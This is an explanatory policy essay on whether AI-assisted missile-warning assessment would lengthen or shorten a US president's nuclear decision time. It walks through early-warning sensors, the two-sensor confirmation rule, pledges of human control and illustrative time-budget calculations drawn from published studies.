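# Whether automated threat assessment would lengthen or compress nuclear decision time

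## From missile launch to presidential decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, command centres, radio links and procedures that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. When the sensors indicate incoming missiles, the state's leader may have only minutes to decide. Some officials and scholars argue that artificial intelligence would assess the warning faster than people can, leaving the leader more time to think. Others argue that tighter launch postures, faster adversaries or leaders who accept the system's assessment without question would use up any time saved.

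### The chain of events in the United States

The first sign of a long-range missile is heat from its engines, which burn for a few minutes after launch. American infrared satellites detect this heat from orbit. In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernization for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects the first indication of a ballistic missile attack to come from the Space-Based Infrared System, the current main generation of these satellites.

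Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Sites in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the shortest flight paths over the Arctic. Radars in Massachusetts and California detect missiles launched from submarines off the coasts. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States closed the south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Hays considers this a weakness, especially because China tested a weapon in 2021 that travels partly in orbit and need not come over the pole. He puts the whole network's warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for a submarine-launched, hypersonic or regional one.

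Before a president can know what is happening, officers have to work out whether a track on a screen is a real launch, how large the attack is, where it came from and where it is going. The military calls this attack characterization, or threat assessment.

Officials handle a missile warning through a series of emergency conferences over secure links, moving to the next as the evidence gets stronger. They first hold a threat assessment conference to review the warning data. If the launch looks real, they convene a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response, then a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. The conferences connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. Each follows a script so that participants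 pass on critical facts quickly, record decisions accurately and complete the required checks. Officials can also stop before the later conferences. In 1979, an error with a training tape at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, produced a false warning of a Soviet strike. Officials held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

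Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and communications equipment. The president keeps a card of codes, the "biscuit", to prove his identity. He chooses among options that planners prepared in advance or that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis.

The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command then turn the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once. Crews in the missile silos check the message against their own codes and launch with a two-key procedure. Submarines stay submerged and receive it by very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a missile in flight.

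### Where the deadline comes from

A president does not have to decide before the warheads arrive, but there is pressure to do so, mainly because of the intercontinental missiles in underground silos. Silos cannot move and their locations are known, so an attacker can aim warheads at each one. If the president wants to be sure of using those missiles, the crews must receive the order and launch them before the incoming warheads land.

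Submarines at sea do not impose this limit. An adversary cannot destroy a submerged submarine without finding it, so an undetected submarine can fire its missiles long after the attack is over. Hays therefore calls submarines the most survivable source of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

Waiting also carries risks. Many of the command centres are near Washington and Colorado Springs, and an attack on them could kill the president or cut the links that would carry his order. Submarines are hard to reach by radio in combat. As a hedge, the United States has airborne command posts, where a senior officer can direct nuclear operations, under classified rules, if the centres on the ground fail. In deciding whether to wait, the president chooses between relying on that system to survive and relying on the sensors.

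Launch on warning means firing on sensor evidence, before any incoming warhead has exploded. Ride-out means waiting until the attack has landed before deciding how to respond. Sources disagree on the meaning of a third term, launch under attack. Hays uses it for a response that comes after the first nuclear detonations on American or allied territory. Older editions of the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms put it after the warning but before the first impact, which makes it almost a synonym for launch on warning. An official who defends the option to "launch under attack" may mean either.

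Hays reports that the war plans contain elements of all three responses, and that officials deliberately keep the choice vague so that no adversary can count on gaining from a surprise first strike. This also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much a quicker assessment by AI would help. A president who fully intends to ride out an attack would gain fairly little from it, since the silo deadline hardly constrains him. If planners expect him to launch on warning, every minute that officers spend on assessment reduces the time he has to think.

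### The two-sensor rule

Officers need evidence from two independent kinds of sensor before they treat an attack as confirmed, a requirement called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, and reflected sunlight can resemble a rocket plume, while radars detect returning radio waves, and space debris can be mistaken for a warhead. A single natural event or broken instrument is unlikely to set off both kinds of sensor. For example, sunlight on a cloud does not produce a radar track.

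Requiring radar to confirm a satellite warning adds time. Infrared satellites can detect a launch while the engines are still burning, but radar cannot detect the missile until it rises into view. Hays thinks a report from the satellites alone might be enough to wake the president, so in practice the process may start before radar confirms or rules out an attack.

New sensors complicate the procedure. The Space-Based Infrared System went through a formal certification for its nuclear role, meant to ensure that it works exactly as intended even in an extreme crisis. The military is now spreading more sensors across several orbits, partly because a few large satellites are easy targets. Some of the new networks may feed data into the warning system without the same certification, and Hays leaves open how much weight officers should give that data.

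He also warns that automated acceleration could bypass the sensors that officers need to corroborate a first report. Software could also weaken the rule less obviously, if one program merges the satellite and radar data into a single score. An error in that program can corrupt both halves of the check, which makes agreement between the two sensors weaker evidence than it appears.

### What is already automatic, and what AI would add

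Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and people have probably never assessed missile warnings entirely on their own. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defence network of that decade, processed radar data to track bombers and guide interceptors towards them. The first missile-warning radars used automated signal processing to filter cluttered returns, which Hays describes as too difficult for unaided operators. By the 1970s the satellites of the Defense Support Program, the predecessor of the present infrared system, used automated recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background.

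Much of this software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe early-warning programs that identify a missile's launch and trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. They write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning people can follow, predict and verify. A machine-learning program instead finds its own patterns in training data, and its operators may struggle to explain why it classed one object as a missile and another as debris.

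Most of the proposals for new AI in the warning chain involve machine learning. The most common is sensor fusion, or combining satellite, radar and other intelligence data into one picture. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that fusion would be useful because sensors collect more and more data, which analysts may not be able to get through quickly enough in a crisis. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile.

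Anomaly detection uses the same techniques to check the warning system itself, by looking for unusual patterns in its readings that point to a faulty instrument. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

Decision support comes later in the chain, closer to the president. Hays imagines something like a wargame run in nearly real time, with software that models how a crisis might escalate, simulates an adversary's reactions and points out options that advisers might overlook. Such a tool would change both what leaders consider and how soon they can consider it.

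Agahi describes a limit that applies to all of these tools. Detecting a launch is a separate task from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires an understanding of the political and military situation that the software may lack.

### How far integration had gone by late 2026

The confirmed uses are modest. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop on the subject with 30 people from government, academia and think tanks. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), states that the United States already uses "classic AI", meaning rule-based software, at several points in its nuclear forces. For example, it merges data from several command centres for tactical early warning, the detection of an attack already under way. The Federation judged that the government was probably exploring machine learning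 as well, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Those data were previously held in separate systems, and NORAD says combining them has made threat assessment faster.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, reports seeing no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Much of the apparent disagreement with other accounts is probably about what counts as AI. Rule-based software has been part of the warning system for decades, but the public record contains far less evidence of modern machine learning there.

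Even so, his conclusion is in tension with what Strategic Command had told Congress six months earlier, in March 2025. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to move towards adopting both in the nuclear systems architecture. He expressed at least an intention, though he described no particular system. Mishra and Reiner point out that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI. In January 2026 Hays found that the United States had still made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

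Participants in the Federation's workshop noted that much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations, and that the government had no agreed guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add it. Competing priorities have also slowed adoption. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mentioned some progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

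Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command in 2026, has spoken with more urgency. He listed NC3 modernization and AI integration side by side when he opened the command's annual deterrence symposium, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. He also told DefenseScoop that AI was letting his staff speed up their decision cycles, in an interview that appeared in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*. In that interview, he and a fellow commander described using AI for planning, routing and logistics, which are very different from judging a missile warning. In an August 2026 speech, he focused on adversaries' AI, which might speed up cyberattacks and targeting and so compress decision timelines, as Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reported.

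The most concrete proposal is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for software from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The software would combine video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Responses are due on 24 September 2026. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. This limit doesn't include the time a sensor takes to detect the missile or the time officials need to confer. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert and send its output either to human analysts or to automated workflows. Contractors must show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems in detecting, characterizing and attributing events, according to Military Times'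 *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

This is a request for prototypes, which the unit did not present as an NC3 project. It still matters for nuclear warning, because missile defence and nuclear warning use some of the same sensors. Shanahan considers this kind of indirect integration, through systems adjacent to NC3, almost certain. He worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see.

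Experts rate the risk of AI at the warning stage differently. Participants in the Federation's workshop placed early warning among the low-stakes uses, with rule-based merging of data in mind. Hays puts automated threat assessment in his highest category of risk, alongside a nuclear strike without human authorization, when opaque or unverified models drive launch-on-warning decisions. He also believes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and give more people more time to confer. The two ratings are compatible because the risk of using AI in early warning depends on the software and the job it does.

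### What the promise of human control covers

Governments have been firmer about keeping humans in control of the launch decision itself. Cotton promised Congress that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged human control in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, though Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The American and Chinese presidents issued a statement on human control in 2024.

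By the Federation's count, four of the five major nuclear powers have endorsed the principle in some form, but they have not agreed on what it means in practice. That was still the case in November 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for cooperative security agreements to turn the principle into operational safeguards.

These pledges concern who decides, but they set no minimum time for the decision and no standard for how thoroughly anyone must check the warning first. A president who approves a strike ninety seconds after reading a computer's assessment keeps the promise just as fully as one who spends ten minutes questioning his advisers. Cotton's wording covers more than most, because it includes actions that inform the decision, but a person in the loop may still have time only to agree.

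Some participants in the Federation's workshop thought that AI could give leaders useful extra time to decide, while others feared that its analyses would encourage leaders to decide sooner and would accelerate a conflict. Participants also observed that governments can create decision time in other ways, some possibly less risky than AI. The Federation recommended that officials compare AI with changes in doctrine, reorganization and simpler technical upgrades before adopting it.

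## What "decision time" measures

Officials and scholars use "decision time" to mean at least four different quantities, and a change that lengthens one may not lengthen the others. People often don't mean the same quantity, which they would need to do to compare AI with other ways of creating decision time.

### Four quantities with one name

Flight time is the interval between a missile's launch and its impact. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives a range of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) uses 30 minutes for missiles from the other side of the planet and 15 for missiles from submarines that have moved closer to the United States. The attacker determines the flight time by choosing the weapon and the launch point, so warning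 software cannot lengthen it.

Characterization time is how long officers take to assess the attack. Most proposals for AI in the warning chain aim to shorten it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect sensor fusion to confirm real threats sooner.

Available deliberation time runs from the leader's briefing to the last moment an order can still take effect. It is the flight time left after officers assess the attack, brief the leader and set aside enough time to carry out an order.

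Deliberation time used is how long the leader spends thinking. A president with seven minutes may decide in one. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), Carter administration officials conceded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but argued that policy should not force him to decide that quickly.

Experts disagree about how much of the available time a president would use. Blair, a former launch officer for land-based missiles, argued that the procedure hurries the president. He wrote that exercises still included "jamming" the president, or pressing him to authorize retaliation before the first warheads land. In some scenarios the briefing lasted as little as 30 seconds. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, reports that conference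 scripts had become more conversational and stresses that a president can take as long as he likes or choose not to use nuclear weapons at all.

Nobody has observed how long a president would deliberate with missiles apparently on the way, so neither side had a real case to study. According to Chambers and colleagues, officers identified every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to launch. They interviewed 33 experts, including current and former officials, and admit that many of their conclusions are subjective. Blair wanted to abolish the silo-based missiles that create most of the time pressure.

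Speakers also differ in whose time they mean. In August 2026, Admiral Correll warned about adversaries' AI shortening American timelines. Other commanders want the United States to be the faster side. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the silo missiles and nuclear bombers, told a 2025 symposium that speed was probably the most critical thing AI could offer, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Chambers and colleagues value a prompt American launch option partly because Russian leaders who expect a response within minutes would be less sure of controlling escalation. Such speed puts pressure on an adversary but doesn't give the president more time to think.

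### Why published estimates differ

Published estimates of the president's time to decide run from two minutes to ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives him two to three minutes at best, out of about thirty. Blair told The Japan Times in 2017 that a president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire the silo missiles at Russia. His 2018 article gives six minutes or less for some high-threat situations.

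*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed account, a minute-by-minute timeline of a Russian missile attack. A satellite detects the missiles one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officials spend the next five minutes notifying the president and getting advisers on the line. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president between minutes 9 and 10, and the president then has until minute 17 to decide. Sending the order and launching U.S. missiles takes up the remaining ten minutes before Russian warheads begin to land at about minute 27.

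That makes seven minutes for deliberation. Blair's three figures are compatible if ten minutes is an upper limit, seven is the result of one scenario, and six describes a harder scenario.

Lewis's much lower figure may come partly from counting from a later point. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. The same timeline leaves two to seven minutes after radar confirmation, and the low end of that range is close to Lewis's estimate.

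Claims about how much time AI could save also differ because they refer to different stages. Sankaran expects AI to speed up characterization only incrementally, because satellites already detect a launch within seconds and computers already process much of the data. General Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, hoped to cut a wait of "a couple of hours" to "a couple of minutes", TWZ reported, but he meant the time his staff need to prepare options after a president tells them what he wants to achieve. Both could be right, because a tool that saves two hours of planning may save almost no time when the president is choosing from ready-made options with missiles already in flight.

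### The time budget

A simple sum connects the first three quantities:

Deliberation time available = flight time − minute at which the verdict is ready − briefing − order transmission and missile fly-out.

Fly-out is the time the missiles need to leave their silos and get clear of the incoming warheads. The calculation holds only if the president wants to save those missiles.

Suppose missiles have a 30-minute flight and the second sensor detects them at minute 9. Officers spend 2 minutes on analysis, so the verdict is ready at minute 11. The briefing takes 4 minutes and carrying out an order takes 9, which leaves the president 30 − 11 − 4 − 9 = 6 minutes to decide.

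These figures are illustrative, but most of them are close to published estimates:

| Step | Illustrative figure | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor detects the missiles | Minute 9 | Minutes 10 to 15 (Blair) |
| Briefing | 4 minutes | 30 seconds to 1 minute, after about 5 minutes of notification and connecting advisers (Blair) |
| Order and fly-out | 9 minutes | Under 5 to 10 minutes (Blair) |

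The low and high estimates of the time needed to carry out a launch order measure different things. In 2018 Blair wrote that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. His 2019 timeline allows ten minutes from the decision to the end of the launch sequence. A 1975 study for the RAND Corporation, held by the National Security Archive, found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision.

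Suppose AI cuts the analysis from 2 minutes to 30 seconds. The verdict is then ready at minute 9.5, which leaves the president 7.5 minutes instead of 6. The extra 90 seconds could be enough to ask an adviser one more question.

If officers instead accept the satellite's evidence without waiting for radar, they can reach a verdict at minute 3, since the satellite detects the launch at minute 1 and analysis takes the original 2 minutes. The president then has 14 minutes, a gain of 8, without any new software. The faster analysis would increase that to 15.5 minutes.

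| Flight time | Evidence | Analysis | Verdict ready | Deliberation time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | Satellite and radar | 2 min | Minute 11 | 6 min |
| 30 min | Satellite and radar | 0.5 min | Minute 9.5 | 7.5 min |
| 30 min | Satellite only | 2 min | Minute 3 | 14 min |
| 30 min | Satellite only | 0.5 min | Minute 1.5 | 15.5 min |
| 15 min | Satellite and radar | 2 min | Minute 6 | −4 min |
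| 15 min | Satellite and radar | 0.5 min | Minute 4.5 | −2.5 min |
| 15 min | Satellite only | 2 min | Minute 3 | −1 min |
| 15 min | Satellite only | 0.5 min | Minute 1.5 | 0.5 min |

The large time saving comes from not waiting for a second sensor to confirm the warning. Faster computing adds only 90 seconds to decision time, whether or not the system waits. If an AI system would still wait for the second sensor, most of the extra minutes claimed for it probably won't appear. Otherwise, the claim depends on how far officers can trust an assessment from one kind of sensor, which depends on error rates.

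The sum assumes that each step begins only after the previous one ends. In Blair's timeline, however, some steps overlap, because the president is briefed on the basis of the first verdict, before the radar report arrives. The steps can overlap in the illustrative case too. If the briefing runs from minute 3 to minute 7 and the president must decide by minute 21, he has 14 minutes to think. Radar confirmation arrives at minute 11, so he has evidence from both sensors for the last 10 minutes. He has as much time as he would if the radar check were dropped, provided he waits for the radar report before giving an order.

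With this overlap, officials would wake the president for more warnings that turn out to be false, and he would begin weighing a nuclear strike on provisional evidence. A country that already works this way can't gain the 8 minutes again by adopting AI.

### When the flight takes 15 minutes

A shorter flight changes decision time more than any software does. Suppose a missile launched from a submarine takes 15 minutes to arrive, and the second sensor detects it at minute 4. If analysis takes 2 minutes, the verdict is ready at minute 6. Briefing then takes 4 minutes and execution takes 9, which leaves −4 minutes for the decision. Cutting the analysis to half a minute still leaves −2.5 minutes.

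Even a satellite-only assessment at minute 3 comes a minute too late to leave the president any time to decide. He has time only if the assessment skips the second sensor and the analysis is faster, and then he has 30 seconds.

Briefing and execution take 13 minutes however quickly officers assess the warning. If a missile's flight lasts 15 minutes, officers would have to finish the assessment less than 2 minutes after launch to leave the president any time to decide. If it lasts 8 minutes, the shortest in Sankaran's range, briefing and execution would take 5 minutes longer than the flight even if the assessment were instant.

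A negative figure means that the United States couldn't launch its silo missiles before the warheads arrived, if the silos were the targets. The president could still retaliate with submarines. In Blair's 2019 timeline, they begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

The result also depends on the incoming missile's target. If the target is Washington, the president's order only has to leave the capital before impact, so the fly-out time of the silo missiles no longer sets the deadline. Blair allows about 3 minutes for authenticating and transmitting an order. With that figure in place of the 9 minutes for execution, a 15-minute flight leaves 2 minutes for deliberation, or 3.5 with faster analysis.

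A small gain in time matters most in this case. Chambers and colleagues also single it out, because a few extra minutes of warning would improve the president's chances of escaping. They think a president who expects to survive would feel less pressure to order a strike at once.

### What physics fixes and what software can shorten

The radar horizon determines how early the second sensor can report. If R is the Earth's radius and h is the missile's height, the radar can detect the missile up to a ground distance of R × arccos(R / (R + h)), ignoring the bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. That distance is about 1,100 kilometres for a missile at a height of 100 kilometres and about 3,400 kilometres for one at 1,000 kilometres. Software can process the radar's signal faster, but it can't make the missile rise above the horizon sooner.

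Governments can gain some of this time by moving the sensors. Hays notes that the first missile-warning radars added minutes of warning against intercontinental missiles. Satellites that follow a missile for more of its flight might also report before the radars do. But they would still detect heat, like the satellite that detected the launch, so agreement between them would not satisfy the two-sensor rule.

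The missile's flight also limits what an early assessment can show. Blair puts the engines' burn time at four to seven minutes, and the missile's speed and direction when the engines stop largely determine where a ballistic warhead will land. An assessment at minute 3, before the engines stop, could report that many missiles have left their silos but give only a rough idea of their targets. A president choosing between a limited response and a massive one would want to know more.

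According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Space Sensors and Missile Defense* (2023), defenders can no longer rely on the first minutes of flight to project where or when a payload will land if it can manoeuvre, so they need to track it for the rest of the way. Officers may therefore know early that an attack is coming but not know its targets until much later, and more computing power can't make up for missing tracking data.

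Software can shorten the work between the arrival of the data and the verdict, but much of this work is already fast. The Defense Innovation Unit's target is five seconds from data to screen, a small fraction of a budget measured in minutes. Human judgment takes longer. Chambers and colleagues describe analysts who interpret the warning data and consider whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation, followed by a conference that draws on several independent sources. To cut 2 minutes of analysis to half a minute, a state would probably have to reduce this human review, not just run the calculations faster.

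In Blair's timeline, the warning teams must give a verdict within 3 minutes of the satellite's first detection, so even an instant assessment would save at most 3 minutes. Chambers and colleagues similarly conclude that in a large-scale attack "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They suggest that, because the gain is so small, the United States could give priority to preventing false alarms.

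Some of the longer delays have little to do with assessing the threat. Blair's timeline gives officials 5 minutes to notify the president and gather his advisers, compared with 3 minutes for the first verdict. He reported that key advisers often failed to join in time during exercises and real incidents, and that sometimes none did. Chambers and colleagues recommend training advisers for these conferences and making sure the communications links work in every scenario, neither of which requires AI.

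AI might save time at other points in the chain. Neuman wants it to choose the fastest and most secure route for an order. In Blair's timeline, staff take about two and a half minutes to format and transmit the order after the president authenticates it, so AI could save little time there unless an attack has damaged the normal links. Chambers and colleagues argue that a visual display would help a president grasp the situation sooner. In the illustrative budget, a display that halved the 4-minute briefing would save 2 minutes, more than the faster analysis saves.

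A shorter briefing can also reduce a president's deliberation. Chambers and colleagues point out that presidents move back and forth between learning about the situation and weighing their options. The questions a president asks during the briefing are therefore part of his deliberation. He gains time if the briefing is shorter because software answers his questions sooner, but he loses some of that deliberation if it is shorter because nobody has time to raise them.

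### Scarcity that comes from nature and scarcity that people create

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish two reasons why decision-makers run short of time. Time is inherently scarce in nuclear early warning because a missile usually lands within 30 minutes of launch. In other settings, an organization creates the scarcity by pushing people to keep up with a machine.

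Their example of induced scarcity is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day. One said he spent about 20 seconds checking a target before authorizing the strike. According to these accounts, the pressure to work quickly came from the analysts' superiors, who judged them by how many targets they approved, and not from an incoming missile.

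When an organization sets the pace, it can let people slow down, and the software's speed does no harm by itself. Faster software could in principle give people more time when a missile's flight sets the pace, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it would do so in nuclear warning, because someone would have to check the output. Even a system with an excellent test record could make a rare error, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. In the illustrative 30-minute case, AI saves 90 seconds in total, so if officers take 90 seconds to check its output, the president is back to 6 minutes.

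The checking might take less time than the analysis it replaces, and Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate how long it would take. Their argument shows that decision time should include the checking, but not that the checking would use up all the time saved. A fair test would measure the time from the arrival of the data to a verdict that officers are willing to pass on, including all their checks.

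The shortage of time for a nuclear decision is partly a choice, because minutes are reserved for execution in order to keep the silo missiles usable. In a 2019 article for the Carnegie Endowment, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton proposes that the president should be able to order a delayed response, an option he calls "decide under attack". If that option were credible, the president could wait until after the first impact to decide, and so would have more time even without a better warning system.

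Chambers and colleagues want to keep the prompt option, which they believe helps deter a Russian first strike. They agree, though, that the pressure to decide quickly depends on the situation. If an attack threatened only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles as well as its submarines and bombers, so a president would have little reason to hurry. They expect intense pressure only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they call extremely unlikely.

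They consider a different case more likely, in which an adversary uses nuclear weapons in a regional war and the president has to decide how to respond. He might feel pressure to act within hours or a few days, but no incoming missile would set a precise deadline. Preparing options in minutes instead of hours, as Cotton hoped, might matter a good deal in that case, while saving 90 seconds on a missile warning would hardly matter.

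## The argument that faster assessment gives leaders more time

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the case for AI in missile warning. Faster missiles are shrinking the time between launch and impact, and software that recognized a launch sooner could "buy back time" for the leader to consider a response. Horowitz uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning. People under time pressure tend to rely on quick judgment, so a leader with more time should be more likely to reason carefully and less likely to order a hasty strike because of a false warning.

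Horowitz also sets out the opposing arguments. He thinks nobody has the evidence to settle the dispute, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems.

### Who makes the argument

General Cotton told a military intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. That sounds like more time to think. He also said in the same speech that Strategic Command had to stay ahead of its adversaries by "enabling faster and better decisions", according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). The two aims are compatible only if the staff work faster and the president gets the time they save.

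Cotton's remarks the following month fit that reading. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, he wanted AI to help his staff get through surveillance data and keep track of their own forces. Both tasks serve the planning work described earlier, not the assessment of a missile warning.

Admiral Correll, who took over in December 2025, talks more about advantage than about time. *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) quotes him as wanting the command to "leverage data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage". The Washington Times (2026) reported that he told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war. Decision advantage usually means deciding sooner or better than an opponent, which doesn't necessarily give the president more time.

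Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation could give decision-makers more time in a crisis by processing information quickly and reducing the steps needed to launch. They added that fewer steps can also mean fewer safeguards if something goes wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre expected well-designed AI to reduce nuclear risk through better warning and more resilient retaliatory forces. Cox and Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability.

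Arms control advocates have made the argument too. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, says AI could leave decision-makers more time by giving them relevant information quickly. Messmer (2025), of the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, suggests in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that leaders could use the time to de-escalate as well as to decide. Shanahan observes that many experts who warn about AI in nuclear command also see possible benefits in early warning.

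### Five premises

The argument is persuasive partly because each step seems reasonable. Written out, it needs five things to be true:

1. Assessing the warning takes up a meaningful share of the available time.
2. AI can shorten the assessment without making it less accurate.
3. The deadline for a decision stays where it is.
4. The minutes saved reach the leader.
5. The leader uses them to think.

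Assessment is most clearly a bottleneck when people have more data than they can read. Cotton spoke of "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", and Horowitz and colleagues expect software to help warning officers tell threats from false cues as data volumes grow. The argument is weaker for the minutes just after a launch. Sankaran points out that the United States designed its warning system to divide up and automate this work so that senior leaders would not face a flood of raw data. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the leader was left "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". In the illustrative time budget, faster analysis saved an American president only 90 seconds.

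Countries with weaker warning systems might gain more. Chinese officials fear that they would fail to detect a sudden strike on their nuclear forces, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and China is investing in AI partly to identify such an attack sooner. But if the problem is a lack of good sensors, faster software won't help much, because it can't assess a launch that no sensor has detected.

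Supporters have reasons to think AI could be faster without being less accurate. Tired, angry or poorly trained people make mistakes, and automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. Horowitz adds that armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly. But software can't analyze data quickly if it has to wait for them, and in 2024 Cotton said Strategic Command still had "a long way to go" in centralizing its data, which came in incompatible formats.

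Errors are harder to rule out. Engineers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. Depp and Scharre suggest adapting the two-sensor rule to software by using two independent AI systems trained on different data, and Higgins makes a similar proposal. This would catch some errors, but it is a weaker check than two kinds of sensor, because a misleading reflection could fool both programs if they analyze the same satellite image.

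The wording of an alert can also force a choice between speed and accuracy. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for five American missiles, and a screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike" at the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who decided that the alarm was false. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a display reporting only what the satellite had measured, a flash, would have been less likely to mislead him. Depp and Scharre make the same point about software that detects a missile being fuelled. The alert "fueling" may prompt an analyst to look for more evidence, while "preparing to launch" supplies a conclusion. The cautious wording takes longer to use because a person still has to interpret it. Some of the time saved by AI may therefore come from letting the software do the interpretation, the step the Soviet system got wrong.

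Faster software doesn't make an incoming missile arrive any sooner, and Horowitz thinks leaders dislike limiting their own options, which gives them a reason to keep the minutes saved. But part of the deadline comes from the wish to launch silo missiles before they are hit, and planners who trust a quicker warning may rely more on that option. Adversaries may also respond with faster weapons. Higgins accepts the argument that faster assessment gives leaders more time, but worries that states will rush to automate and end up with less. Horowitz adds that leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire.

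Saved minutes should reach the leader if officials can start the emergency conferences as soon as the assessment is ready, but officers also need time to check the software's output. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were more concerned about AI outputs that nobody could validate and that were meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people could validate without time pressure. This was expert judgment, not a test result. Missile warning leaves very little time for validation, and if officers skip it to save minutes, they pass any errors on to the president.

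The argument is strongest when checking an answer is much faster than producing it. An analyst may confirm a highlighted track in seconds, even if finding it among thousands of others would have taken minutes. Checking is much harder when a program has merged data from many sensors into a single score, because the analyst would have to repeat much of the work to know whether the score was right.

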